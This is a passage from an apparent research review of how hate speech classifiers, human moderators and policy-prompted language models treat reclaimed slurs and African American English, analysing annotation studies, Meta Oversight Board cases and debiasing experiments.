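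The largest gaps are poor evidence for a rule that every slur counts as hate. One post expressed astonishment that someone had "DOUBLED DOWN" and used the n-word for that person. Perspective's score for it was 0.73 above the share of the six annotators who would report it if the author was in-group, which means at most one of them would have. A post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once had a gap of 0.70. Another post told someone to shut up and called them a compound of the f-word. Every annotator who answered would have reported it if the author was out-group, but Perspective scored it 0.10 or less. In HateCheck's reclaimed-slur tests, the treatment of slurs also varied from word to word.

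Chance and colleagues say that the results for the n-word validate Black users' accounts of having their posts suppressed. The results make those accounts more plausible, but the study did not follow any post through a platform's moderation.

### Which flags are errors if members disagree?

Suppose a classifier flags a post containing the f-slur, and two of six gay annotators would also report it. The flag is a mistake if the majority decides. But a site that wants to protect its most easily hurt members might act when even one person objects, which would make the flag correct. Testing the classifier again won't settle which standard to use.

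Chance and colleagues compared the same Perspective scores with annotators' verdicts under two voting rules. For n-word posts by in-group authors, the distance between scores and verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 when one annotator could condemn a post and 0.74 when it took a majority.

Some errors are not a matter of taste. Almost nobody wanted to report the post about cigarettes, so flagging it would be wrong under any rule that requires more than one objection. An auditor could start with posts that no annotator would report and count how many the classifier flags. The count would miss many disputed errors, but it would not depend on the choice of voting rule.

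The annotators agreed on one principle more than their alphas suggest. For each slur, they were less willing to report a post if its author was in-group, by 30 percentage points for the n-word, about 28 for the f-word and 16 for the b-word. A model that receives only the text can't apply this principle because it isn't given the author's identity.

Under a written policy such as Meta's, the test is how someone used the slur and whether their intention is clear. The annotators instead said what they would want a model to report, and a person might think that Meta's policy allows a post and still want it removed. But the annotators agreed even less about whether a slur was reclaimed, which is close to what Meta's reviewers must decide. The study distinguished two kinds of reclamation, expressions of pride and of camaraderie. Combining them raised alpha to only 0.10 for the f-word and 0.21 for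 the b-word, and lowered it to -0.03 for the n-word.

If people from the community disagree about what an author meant, Meta can fairly call the intention unclear, and its policy then permits removal. Many of the posts in this study would therefore be weak evidence that a system contradicts Meta's policy. The strongest evidence would come from posts whose authors make their intention obvious, and the Oversight Board's cases help provide it.

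### Seven posts that Meta restored

Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts, though it can reject the Board's wider recommendations. The best documented case began in November 2021, when an Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men. In the caption, the author described being abused with one of these words and wanting "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

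Within three hours, two users had reported the post for sexual content. One moderator took no action, and another removed the post as hate speech. The author appealed, and a third moderator restored it. After another user reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it again and a fifth rejected the author's second appeal. A Meta employee then happened to notice the case and passed it to an internal team, which restored the post. The Oversight Board called the removal a clear error, because the policy allowed people to use slurs in an empowering way and to quote hate speech in order to condemn it.

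All five reviewers were people fluent in Arabic, so the case is not evidence about a classifier. It is also weak evidence for a hidden rule, because three reviewers found a violation and two left the post up or restored it. A trained model would have given the same post the same score each time.

In 2026 the Oversight Board published two decisions on similar posts. *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, from April, concerns a series of Instagram images from Brazil about older generations of lesbians, whose relationships people usually described as very close friendships. *Slurs in Positive Context*, published on 16 June, covers five posts from different countries. By then Meta had renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct". The policy defined slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sexual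 orientation, but it kept the exception for self-referential or empowering uses when the intention is clear.

| Post | Who removed it, according to the decision | Meta's reason for restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic insults for effeminate men | Human moderators, twice | It discussed and condemned slurs |
| Brazil: older lesbian couples | Not stated | The removed image contained no slur |
| Greece: interview with a drag queen | Not stated | The speaker used the slur self-referentially |
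| Germany: Turkish speaker in Berlin | Not stated | The speaker used the slur self-referentially |
| Ecuador: "my cholo", to a friend | Not stated | The word is often affectionate in Ecuador |
| United States: rap battle with "cracker" | Not stated | The rappers used slurs self-referentially |
| India: story of Udaiya Chamar, a revolutionary | Not stated | It raised awareness of Dalit history |

Software may have removed the six posts from 2025, but neither of Meta's statements about them identifies who or what did the reviewing. *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) attributes five of the removals to an "initial review", and *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) uses the same phrase for the Brazilian post. In January 2025, before the six posts appeared, Meta had announced that it would rely less on automation to enforce this policy and more on users' reports. It kept the option of automatic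 removal, so the announcement doesn't rule out software.

The Greek and German posts come closest to the ideal test. The Greek drag queen used the slur to describe their own walk and clothes, and the person in Berlin used it for themselves while joking about shocking other Turkish speakers. Both intentions were clear and the policy allowed both uses, but Meta removed both posts. Meta restored the others for more varied reasons. In one, a white rapper answers a Black rapper by replacing the n-word with "cracker", which is a less familiar case of reclaiming a slur. The Indian video names a historical figure whose name contains the disputed word.

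The Brazilian post is a weak example of the pattern. The user who posted it said that lesbians like her use "sapatão" to reclaim it, but the word was in two of the other images, and the image Meta removed only described the relationships. Confusion between images is at least as likely an explanation as a hidden criterion about lesbians. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes Meta's trouble with posts that contain several images. In that case, moderators assessed only an image that contained slurs and missed the rest of the poem, though that doesn't explain why an image without a slur was removed in Brazil.

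Unlike studies that rely on annotators, the six cases from 2026 don't require anyone to decide which members of the community were right, because Meta agreed that the removals had broken its own policy. But these are summary decisions, which the Board issues only when Meta has reversed itself after the Board raised the case, so Meta's admission of error in all six follows from how the Board sorts its cases.

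For the same reason, the cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. If Meta wrongly removed just 1% of a million posts with reclaimed slurs, that would be 10,000 posts, and the Board could easily find five to include in a decision. It could also find five if Meta wrongly removed half of the million. The cases do show that such removals happen in several languages and continued after the Board criticised one in 2022.

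Meta's internal audits could show how accurately it handles reclaimed slurs. In September 2024 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta publish its audits of how accurately people and automated systems enforce its hate speech policy, in a form that allows comparisons between languages. Meta has since announced a new measurement system and promised to share data as it matures, but in June 2026 the Board described the data as "yet to be shared by Meta". Even once published, the data may not show how well Meta handles reclaimed slurs. In 2022 Meta's assessments did not separately measure whether reviewers could tell a reclaimed slur from a hateful one, and a good overall accuracy rate could hide a very bad rate for reclaimed slurs.

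### Slur lists that users cannot read

Meta's public policy defines slurs but does not list them. Meta keeps internal lists, one for each "market", a combination of countries and languages or dialects. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* explains how a word gets onto a list. A regional team studies how people use the word and collects at least 50 posts that contain it, and policy staff then review the evidence. Meta says it audits the lists every year.

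One of the words in the Arabic post was "zamel". After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta removed the word from its Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, the western part of North Africa. Suppose an auditor had then submitted the same joke in Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and found that Meta removed only the Moroccan version. Without access to the lists, the auditor might have mistaken a written decision about one word in one market for an unwritten criterion against Moroccan speech. Even the Board could not establish whether Meta enforced such a listing only in the relevant market or everywhere.

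The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* describes the automated removal of a comment containing the word "tugeges", which nobody claimed to be reclaiming. Meta had added the word to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024 as an insult to Kikuyu people, although many Kenyans also used it for anyone who follows a politician blindly. Around February 2025, Meta's software found the word in a comment about an election and deleted the comment, and a moderator upheld the deletion on appeal. In July 2025, after questions from the Board, Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment.

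Meta removed "tugeges" under a written rule that it had not published. Someone testing the system from outside would have found that the word triggered removal and that no published rule named it, so the criterion would have looked unwritten. The software enforced the rule as written, and the Board objected to the rule itself, saying that Meta should not have listed the word.

The lists explain why certain words attract attention, but not why reviewers ignored the exception. Meta says the lists come with guidance that permits self-referential and explicitly positive uses of a slur, as well as posts that discuss or condemn it. If that guidance was in force in 2021, removing the Arabic post broke both Meta's internal rules and its public ones.

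Other parts of the internal guidance may have pushed reviewers towards removal. When context is lacking and no permitted use applies, Meta tells them to "err towards considering the content violating". The public policy says only that Meta "may" remove a post whose intention is unclear. Reviewers who follow the internal default will therefore remove more reclaimed slurs than the public wording suggests, even if they have no dislike of the people who use them. The caption of the Arabic post did give context, however, by stating the post's purpose in two languages.

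The language of the guidance could also matter. Reviewers of Arabic posts worked from detailed instructions in English, which the Board thought often relied on the structure of American English. The Board recommended translating them into Arabic, but Meta declined, arguing that all its reviewers were fluent in English and that translations would lag behind a text it updates constantly.

The three moderators who found a violation might therefore have misread the English guidance, followed the default too eagerly, or treated any listed word as forbidden. Only the last would mean they applied an unwritten criterion. Meta told the Board that it could not explain the mistake, because its moderators do not record their reasons.

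## Tracing the criteria to annotators and training data

Like Meta's moderators, the people who label training data rarely record their reasons, so researchers have to infer them from the labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that ordinary annotation loses the link between each label and the guideline behind it, and proposes that annotators record their reasons. An auditor could then find the tweets that annotators had labeled toxic without naming any rule.

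An unwritten criterion could enter a classifier through the annotators' opinions, the instructions they received or the choice of texts they labelled. During training, a model can also learn a criterion that no annotator applied. The most informative studies change one of these factors and keep the rest the same.

### Dialect in the labels

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues looked for AAE in two of the training sets from the dialect comparisons, Davidson's 25,000 tweets and Founta's 100,000. Crowd workers had labelled both. Sap and colleagues used Blodgett and colleagues' vocabulary model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be AAE, then correlated that estimate with the labels. The correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in Davidson's set and 0.35 with "abusive" in Founta's.

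The pattern was different for hate speech labels, with a correlation of 0.14 in Founta's set and -0.06 in Davidson's. When the researchers left out tweets containing the n-word ending in "-a", the 0.14 correlation fell to 0.05, so most of it depended on that one word. No single word explained the correlations with "offensive" and "abusive".

They then trained a classifier on each set and measured how often it flagged test tweets that the set's annotators had called harmless. The first classifier labelled 46% of these tweets offensive when they were in AAE, compared with 9% when they were in white-aligned English. The second labelled 26% and 4.5% abusive, respectively. The 46% figure is uncertain. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, divided Davidson's tweets in the same way and found only 49 harmless AAE tweets in the test data, which would give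 that figure a margin of error of about 14 points.

The pattern also appeared in tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. On average, the first model gave tweets by Black authors a 20% probability of being offensive and tweets by white authors 13.5%. Nobody had labelled these tweets, and Sap and colleagues assumed that the two groups' tweets were equally toxic.

The two training sets were unrepresentative samples of what people write, so none of this shows that the annotators misjudged anything. Davidson's team found its tweets by searching for terms from HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary. That search could pick up an AAE speaker's tweet that greeted a friend with a listed word, but would rarely pick up one about the weather. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021)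 reports that annotators gave 98% of the AAE tweets in Davidson's set a toxic label, compared with 80% of those in standard American English. In Founta's set the shares were 84% and 26%. Either set therefore gives a model very few harmless examples of AAE, whatever the annotators think of the dialect.

Scores from Perspective suggest how much the choice of tweets matters. When Sap and colleagues ran it on both training sets in December 2018, its toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45. The correlation was 0.06 among 100,000 random tweets from the collection of Blodgett and colleagues. Perspective was the same each time, so the difference comes from the tweets. Correlations shrink when few of the texts are toxic, which explains some of the drop, but a researcher who studied only the two training sets would have greatly overestimated the link between dialect and toxicity scores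 across Twitter.

The search terms also created a criterion that surely nobody believed in. HateBase lists "yankees", "bird" and "charlie", which usually have nothing to do with hate, so tweets about baseball got into Davidson's set. Annotators presumably labeled them harmless, and a simple model trained on the labels learned to treat "yankees" as a sign that a tweet was harmless.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

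To separate the annotators' influence from that of the tweet selection, Sap and colleagues had new workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate 1,351 tweets from the two sets. Five people in each of three groups rated every tweet. The control group saw only the text. The second group also saw a line giving the tweet's likely dialect, and the third saw one giving the author's likely race. For example, a worker might read "I swear I saw his ass yesterday", which means "I swear I saw him", with a note that an AI system had classified it as African American English. (Perspective gave a similar sentence a toxicity score of 95% and its plain equivalent 6%.) Workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

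The table shows their answers about AAE tweets. The averages count "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

| | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 110 | 143 | 81 |
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to anyone: average | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
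| Offensive to you: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Offensive to you: average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings for "anyone", but only the author's likely race did so for "you". The note about dialect therefore changed what workers expected other people to find offensive, but it isn't clear that it changed their own reactions.

Because all three groups rated the same tweets, the choice of tweets can't explain the differences. At least part of the penalty on AAE must arise when annotators read a tweet without knowing its dialect or who wrote it.

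But the workers who saw the notes also received extra instructions stating that the n-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, or when Black people use them. The instructions for the third group included worked examples, one of which marked "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game" as not toxic. The experiment therefore gave workers both a fact about the tweet and something close to a rule for labelling it. Some workers may have learned that "his ass" can mean "him", while others may have still disliked the phrase but followed the instructions. If many workers did the latter, the experiment shows mainly that annotators follow instructions. Sap and colleagues also warn that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

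The results don't show how much of the bias in the original labels came from annotators' unfamiliarity with AAE. The control group's ratings correlated at 0.59 with Davidson's labels and only 0.33 with Founta's, so the new task reproduced the original ones imperfectly. Sap and colleagues also report the effect only for AAE tweets, but a reminder that words mean different things to different speakers might make people more relaxed about swearing in any dialect.

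### Annotators' beliefs and race

Two years later, in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked which annotators object to AAE and why. In their first study, 641 American crowd workers rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, such as traditionalism and racist beliefs. Five posts were in AAE and contained no swearing, five contained swearing, and five were anti-Black. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The 270 AAE posts in this set could also contain swearing or slurs.

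In the first study, people who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist. The correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. No attitude predicted how offensive people found these posts. In the second study, conservatives and people with traditional values rated AAE posts as more offensive, while the association with racist beliefs narrowly missed statistical significance. Conservatives also rated posts with the n-word ending in "-a" as more racist.

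The paper's summary reports strong associations between annotators' beliefs and their ratings. That description fits the results for anti-Black posts, which annotators with racist beliefs found much less offensive (a correlation of -0.51). The evidence that prejudice drives the ratings of AAE posts is weak for posts without swearing and only somewhat stronger for posts that may contain it.

The researchers had expected white annotators to find AAE more offensive than Black annotators did, but they found no significant difference. In the first study the gap was 0.14 standard deviations. With only about 83 Black participants, that study could not rule out a modest difference, though it did rule out a large one. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

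Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, did find a racial difference. For part of the POPQUORN dataset, they recruited 262 people to match the US population by age, sex and race, and had them rate 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). With age, gender and education held equal, Black participants' ratings of the same comments were 0.29 points higher than white participants'.

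The two results are compatible because the studies used different texts. Pei and Jurgens chose comments of varying offensiveness, with extra borderline ones, and did not select for AAE. Someone can be quicker to take offence at a hostile comment without objecting to a dialect. There is a hint of this in the 2021 study, where Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators rated them 3.59. Black annotators might also be stricter in general but more lenient towards AAE, in which case the two tendencies could cancel out on AAE posts.

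The POPQUORN gap is also less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. The statistical model allowed for some comments being worse than others, but apparently not for differences in raters' strictness. Each person rated about 50 comments, so a few unusually strict Black participants could account for much of the gap.

A company that hired more Black annotators to protect AAE speakers might therefore end up with more flags overall. Neither study compared people who speak AAE with people who don't, though speakers are the ones who would know that "his ass" can mean "him".

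Annotators' beliefs about the people mentioned in a post can also affect their labels. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked a politically balanced sample of Americans to rate eight groups, including Muslims, women and liberals, for warmth and competence. The participants then labelled 56 posts about these groups from Gab, a social network. Expert annotators had disagreed about all of these posts. Participants labelled 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point they gave it for competence on an eight-point scale. Warmth ratings made no significant difference.

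If a group's competence rating rose from the bottom of the scale to the top, the number of hate labels would rise by about 23%. Annotators who thought little of a group labeled fewer hostile posts about it as hate, so a classifier trained on their labels would tend to miss hate against that group. Most of the errors in this literature are the opposite kind, in which classifiers flag harmless posts that mention a group.

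Davani and colleagues also found that stereotypes embedded in ordinary language were associated with expert annotators' labels and with a classifier's mistakes. That association doesn't show that the classifier learned the stereotypes from the annotators. As the researchers explain, a classifier can learn a stereotype from labels or from the text used to train its underlying language model before it sees any labels.

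### Asking for an opinion or prescribing a rule

When an annotator who dislikes AAE labels it offensive, whether that is a mistake depends on what the annotator was asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish between descriptive annotation, which asks people what they think, and prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying how people feel about swearing needs descriptive annotation, while a company that wants a model to enforce its policy needs prescriptive annotation.

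Descriptive annotation asks for annotators' opinions, so their unwritten criteria are part of what the researcher wants to collect. If the question is "Do you find this offensive?", an annotator can validly say yes because of the spelling. Such answers become a problem when someone uses them to train a moderation model that enforces a policy that doesn't mention spelling. Both experiments by Sap and colleagues asked for opinions, so they show what annotators might add to a policy if nothing prevented them from doing so.

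Röttger and colleagues tested how much a written rule affects annotation. They randomly divided 60 British crowd workers into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 tweets from Davidson's set, all of which had split the original annotators two to one. The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
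|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Under the short definition, hate speech is abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to that group. Annotators given this definition agreed with each other no more than annotators asked for their opinions, and the two sets of annotators disagreed about much the same tweets. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people who receive little guidance fall back on their own views.

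The instructions for Perspective's raters look much closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines. A company can publish a rule, show it to every annotator and still end up with labels that reflect the annotators' opinions. In the study by Davani and colleagues, participants had to confirm that they understood a definition of hate speech before they could start, but 371 of the 1,228 recruits failed the quality checks, which included two posts that plainly matched the definition.

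High agreement doesn't prove that annotators used only the written criteria, since twenty people with the same prejudice would also agree. Röttger and colleagues did not look at dialect, so their experiment can't show whether detailed guidelines would have protected AAE. They also accept that no guideline covers every post and that biases can persist where one does. (They cite the two studies by Sap and colleagues as showing that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate AAE as toxic, but the 2021 study found no significant difference between white and Black annotators.)

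They place Davidson's dataset in neither group and describe Founta's as moderately prescriptive, because its annotators had fine-grained definitions of each category. Those annotators still labelled 84% of the AAE tweets as toxic. Either the definitions were not detailed enough to prevent this, or the choice of tweets had already skewed the sample.

### Attempts to remove the criterion

If researchers change one part of the training and the penalty on AAE shrinks, that part was contributing to it. Dixon and colleagues had used this reasoning when they added harmless examples containing identity terms. Xia and colleagues changed how the model learns but kept the same tweets and labels.

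Their system has three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict the toxicity label, and an adversary uses the same numbers to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. The encoder and classifier train together to minimise

α × (error in predicting the label) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%).

The second term rewards the encoder for hiding the dialect, and Xia and colleagues gave it most of the weight by setting α to 0.05. If the encoder succeeded completely, the classifier could not penalise a tweet for being in AAE, because the encoder's output would contain no sign of the dialect.

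On Founta's set, the share of harmless AAE tweets labelled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. On 20,000 tweets from the collection of Blodgett and colleagues, which the researchers assumed were all harmless, it fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. On Davidson's set, the share labelled offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attributed the failure to the lack of harmless AAE tweets to test on. Halevy and colleagues had even fewer in their version of the test data, only about 13 out of 502, so reclassifying one tweet would change the false-positive rate by about 8 percentage points.

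The encoder never hid the dialect very well. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most 10 points, and longer training made the classifier much worse at predicting toxicity labels. The remaining false positives are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do if it couldn't detect AAE. The link between the two kinds of accuracy is more informative, because it suggests that some of the same features identify AAE and predict bad labels. Swear words are an obvious candidate. Rewarding a model for matching these labels encourages it to keep using such features.

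*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* compares changes to the training method with changes to the data, using Founta's tweets. One approach trained the main model alongside a helper that received only the dialect estimate. The helper was meant to capture what dialect alone could predict, and the researchers then discarded it. Another approach kept only the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that easy ones encourage shortcuts.

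The third approach changed some of the labels. The researchers took AAE tweets labeled toxic and had GPT-3, a language model, rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier trained on the original labels labeled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to match. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

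The table's first column of results shows the false-positive rate on AAE tweets. The other two columns show how often each model flagged 12,000 tweets by authors who had stated their race.

| Training | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| With dialect helper | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
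| Relabelled | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

The helper made little difference. Training on the hardest tweets lowered the false-positive rate but barely narrowed the gap between Black and white authors, from 5.4 points to 5.3. Changing the labels of about 1% of the tweets reduced the gap to 3.7 points. Since the tweets stayed the same, this is direct evidence that the labels caused part of the penalty.

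It's weaker evidence that the annotators disliked the dialect, because the rewriting often removed swear words as well. GPT-3 turned "Retweet if you fuck with this" into "Retweet if you like this", and the label changed from toxic to harmless. The correction may therefore have trained the model not to flag friendly swearing, which would help AAE speakers without having much to do with AAE.

About two-thirds of the gap remained after the relabelling. The original classifier's predictions determined which labels changed, so a harmless tweet kept its toxic label whenever the classifier also labelled the rewritten version toxic. The collection still contained few harmless AAE tweets, and the underlying model had been pretrained on a large amount of other text. The remaining gap might also reflect a real difference in how often the sampled users wrote something toxic, since nobody had checked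 their tweets for toxicity.

The persistence of bias therefore isn't enough to identify its source. Halevy and colleagues found that racial bias also survived two other training methods, one designed to make models rely more on the context of words like "ass" and the other to equalise false-positive rates. The bias shrank substantially when they sent flagged AAE tweets to a second classifier, which had trained on many unlabelled tweets by Black-aligned users and then on labelled AAE tweets. Those labels came from the same biased datasets, so part of the original problem may have been that the first model had trained on too little AAE to interpret it, which better guidelines for annotators would not fix.

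## Language models that are given the written policy

Training labels would matter less if a model could apply the written policy directly. In the newer design, a platform gives a language model a prompt (its input text) containing the platform's rules followed by a post, and the model classifies whether the post breaks the rules.

### A policy in the prompt

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes the design. The prompt combines an instruction, a policy *P* and some content *C*. The model returns the probability that *C* violates *P*, and the operator flags the content if that probability exceeds a threshold. Perspective computes its score from *C* alone. If Jigsaw had rewritten its definition of toxicity, the scores would have stayed the same until someone retrained the model.

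Guard models, which are language models trained to judge text or prompts against a list of harm categories, fall between the two designs. Meta trained its Llama Guard on a fixed list of risks, such as violence and self-harm. An operator can put another list in the prompt, but *DynaGuard* (2025) describes the model's ability to adapt outside toxicity as limited.

Developers of newer models expect operators to supply their own rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that interpret whatever policy a developer provides. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model with a default list of more than 80 risk types, which the operator can narrow, extend or replace. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accepts a policy in ordinary prose and can write out its reasoning before the verdict, so that a person can review it.

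In all of these, the wording of the policy can directly change the decision, which should leave less room for unwritten criteria. But the weights the model learned in training still determine how much each word of the policy and the post counts.

Putting the policy in the prompt also allows a new test, in which an auditor changes the policy and keeps the post fixed. Counterfactual substitution normally changes the post instead. For example, "You play like a drunk goat" breaks the rules of a forum that bans insults but is fine on one that permits them. A model that flags it under both policies must be responding to something other than the rule in its prompt.

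Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave written rules to more than 20 language models. They wrote four sets of rules and applied each to the same 2,000 texts. The rules for shopping reviews ban all insults, while those for a live esports chat ban only insults about gender and a few kinds of hate and discrimination. When GPT-4.1 flagged a text under the shopping rules, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 51% under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models react to offensive-sounding words even where the rules permit them.

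That may be so, but there is a simpler explanation. Far fewer texts break the esports rules, because those rules allow general insults, the most common violation in the collection. Suppose a model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 31% of permitted texts. If 1,000 of the 2,000 texts break the rules, 72% of its flags are correct. If only 575 do, the figure falls to 51%, even though the model is no more likely to flag a permitted text. The answer key also came mostly from a panel of three language models, which may have the same tendency the test was meant to detect. It would be more informative to count how often a model still flags a text after a rule change permits it.

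### Nine systems and 300 posts

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because whether a post is allowed depends on how its author uses the slur. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama) and Perspective on the 300 posts containing the n-word, f-word or b-word that community members had annotated for Chance's earlier study. They first compared each moderation system's written policy with its decisions.

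| System | Written policy on hate | Treatment of reclaimed slurs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Bans content that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics | Flagged f-word and n-word posts at high rates |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Bans attacks on identity, names racial slurs, allows positive references to groups | Flagged too many |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate | Often gave raised scores for hate and harassment |
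| WildGuard (AllenAI) | Has a category for hate speech but no definition | Flagged all of them |

An affectionate use of the n-word between Black friends does not demean anyone, so Llama Guard's policy gives no reason to flag it. Llama Guard still put nearly everything it flagged in the hate category, whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. ShieldGemma's flags are harder to call errors because its policy explicitly mentions racial slurs, and WildGuard has no definition to check its flags against.

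Chance and Chang then compared all nine systems with the annotators' majority view of whether each slur was reclaimed. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 again means no better than chance, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the b-word, and nearly every system scored below zero on the n-word. A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

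These results reflect the annotators as well as the systems. In the earlier study, the annotators agreed little on whether a slur was reclaimed for any of the three words. For the n-word, with pride and camaraderie combined as they are here, their agreement was no better than chance. If people's votes on the n-word posts are close to random, no system can agree with the majority much more often than chance. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems do worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. They may be right, but unreliable labels would produce the same pattern.

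The verdicts and the labels also measure different things. Chance and Chang treat an "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard, or the equivalent flag from WildGuard or ShieldGemma, as an answer of "derogatory". But a proud use of a slur can still break a rule on sexual content, and one gay man can insult another without breaking a rule on hate. A post is labeled derogatory if most annotators saw neither pride nor camaraderie in it, which could include posts that used the b-word for a dog. The annotators also answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, and the moderation systems were not given this information.

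WildGuard's 100% is the most striking figure in the study, but it's hard to interpret. AllenAI built WildGuard mainly to screen people's requests to chatbots, rather than tweets. WildGuard also flagged almost all the derogatory posts. Because every post in the collection contains a slur, we can't tell whether the slurs triggered the flags or WildGuard would flag most tweets. Testing it on a few hundred ordinary tweets would have answered that.

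The results for Omni-Moderation are uncertain for another reason. Chance and Chang describe it in one place as returning scores for categories such as hate and harassment, and in another as answering prompts and writing explanations. They don't reconcile these descriptions, so it isn't clear which results a platform using the service should expect.

### One more sentence in the policy

To test whether better instructions would help, Chance and Chang also gave the general-purpose models definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told them to assume the author was a member of the group. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse. The researchers made both changes at once, so the improvement may have come from the information about the author.

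The definitions affected the models' explanations more obviously, which came to include many words such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the new prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. Models can evidently repeat a policy's vocabulary whichever verdict they give, so an operator can't assume from such an explanation that the policy led to the verdict.

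ShieldGemma is a cleaner test because the researchers changed only its policy, adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement they report for any system.

But the new sentence lowered the scores of derogatory posts too. ShieldGemma's estimate of the probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. On n-word posts, the falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. On b-word posts, scores fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). The threshold was 0.5, so a fall of 0.13 changes the verdict only on a post that had scored between 0.5 and 0.63.

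A general fall in scores can raise F1 even if a system gets no better at telling reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 posts are reclaimed and the other 40 are derogatory. A system that passes 35% of posts at random will pass about 21 reclaimed posts and 14 derogatory ones, for an F1 of 0.44. If it passes 70% at random, it will pass about 42 and 28, for an F1 of 0.65. Those figures are nearly the same as ShieldGemma's before and after the change. A system that passed every post would have an F1 of 0.75.

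Chance and Chang call the fall in scores uniform, although on average it was about twice as large for reclaimed posts. That difference does not necessarily mean that ShieldGemma recognised these posts as reclaimed, because the same change in odds moves a score less when it is near 0 or 1. For example, dividing the odds of a violation by 1.7 lowers a score of 0.60 to 0.47, but a score of 0.90 only to 0.84.

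The permission also didn't fully work. If ShieldGemma had passed every reclaimed post, its F1 would have been at least 0.74, however it classified the others. Its actual F1 was 0.64, so it must have flagged at least a fifth of the reclaimed posts. Something about those posts led the model to flag them even though the policy expressly allowed them. To the extent that we trust the labels, this is good evidence of an unwritten criterion.

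### Content the policy names and the model misses

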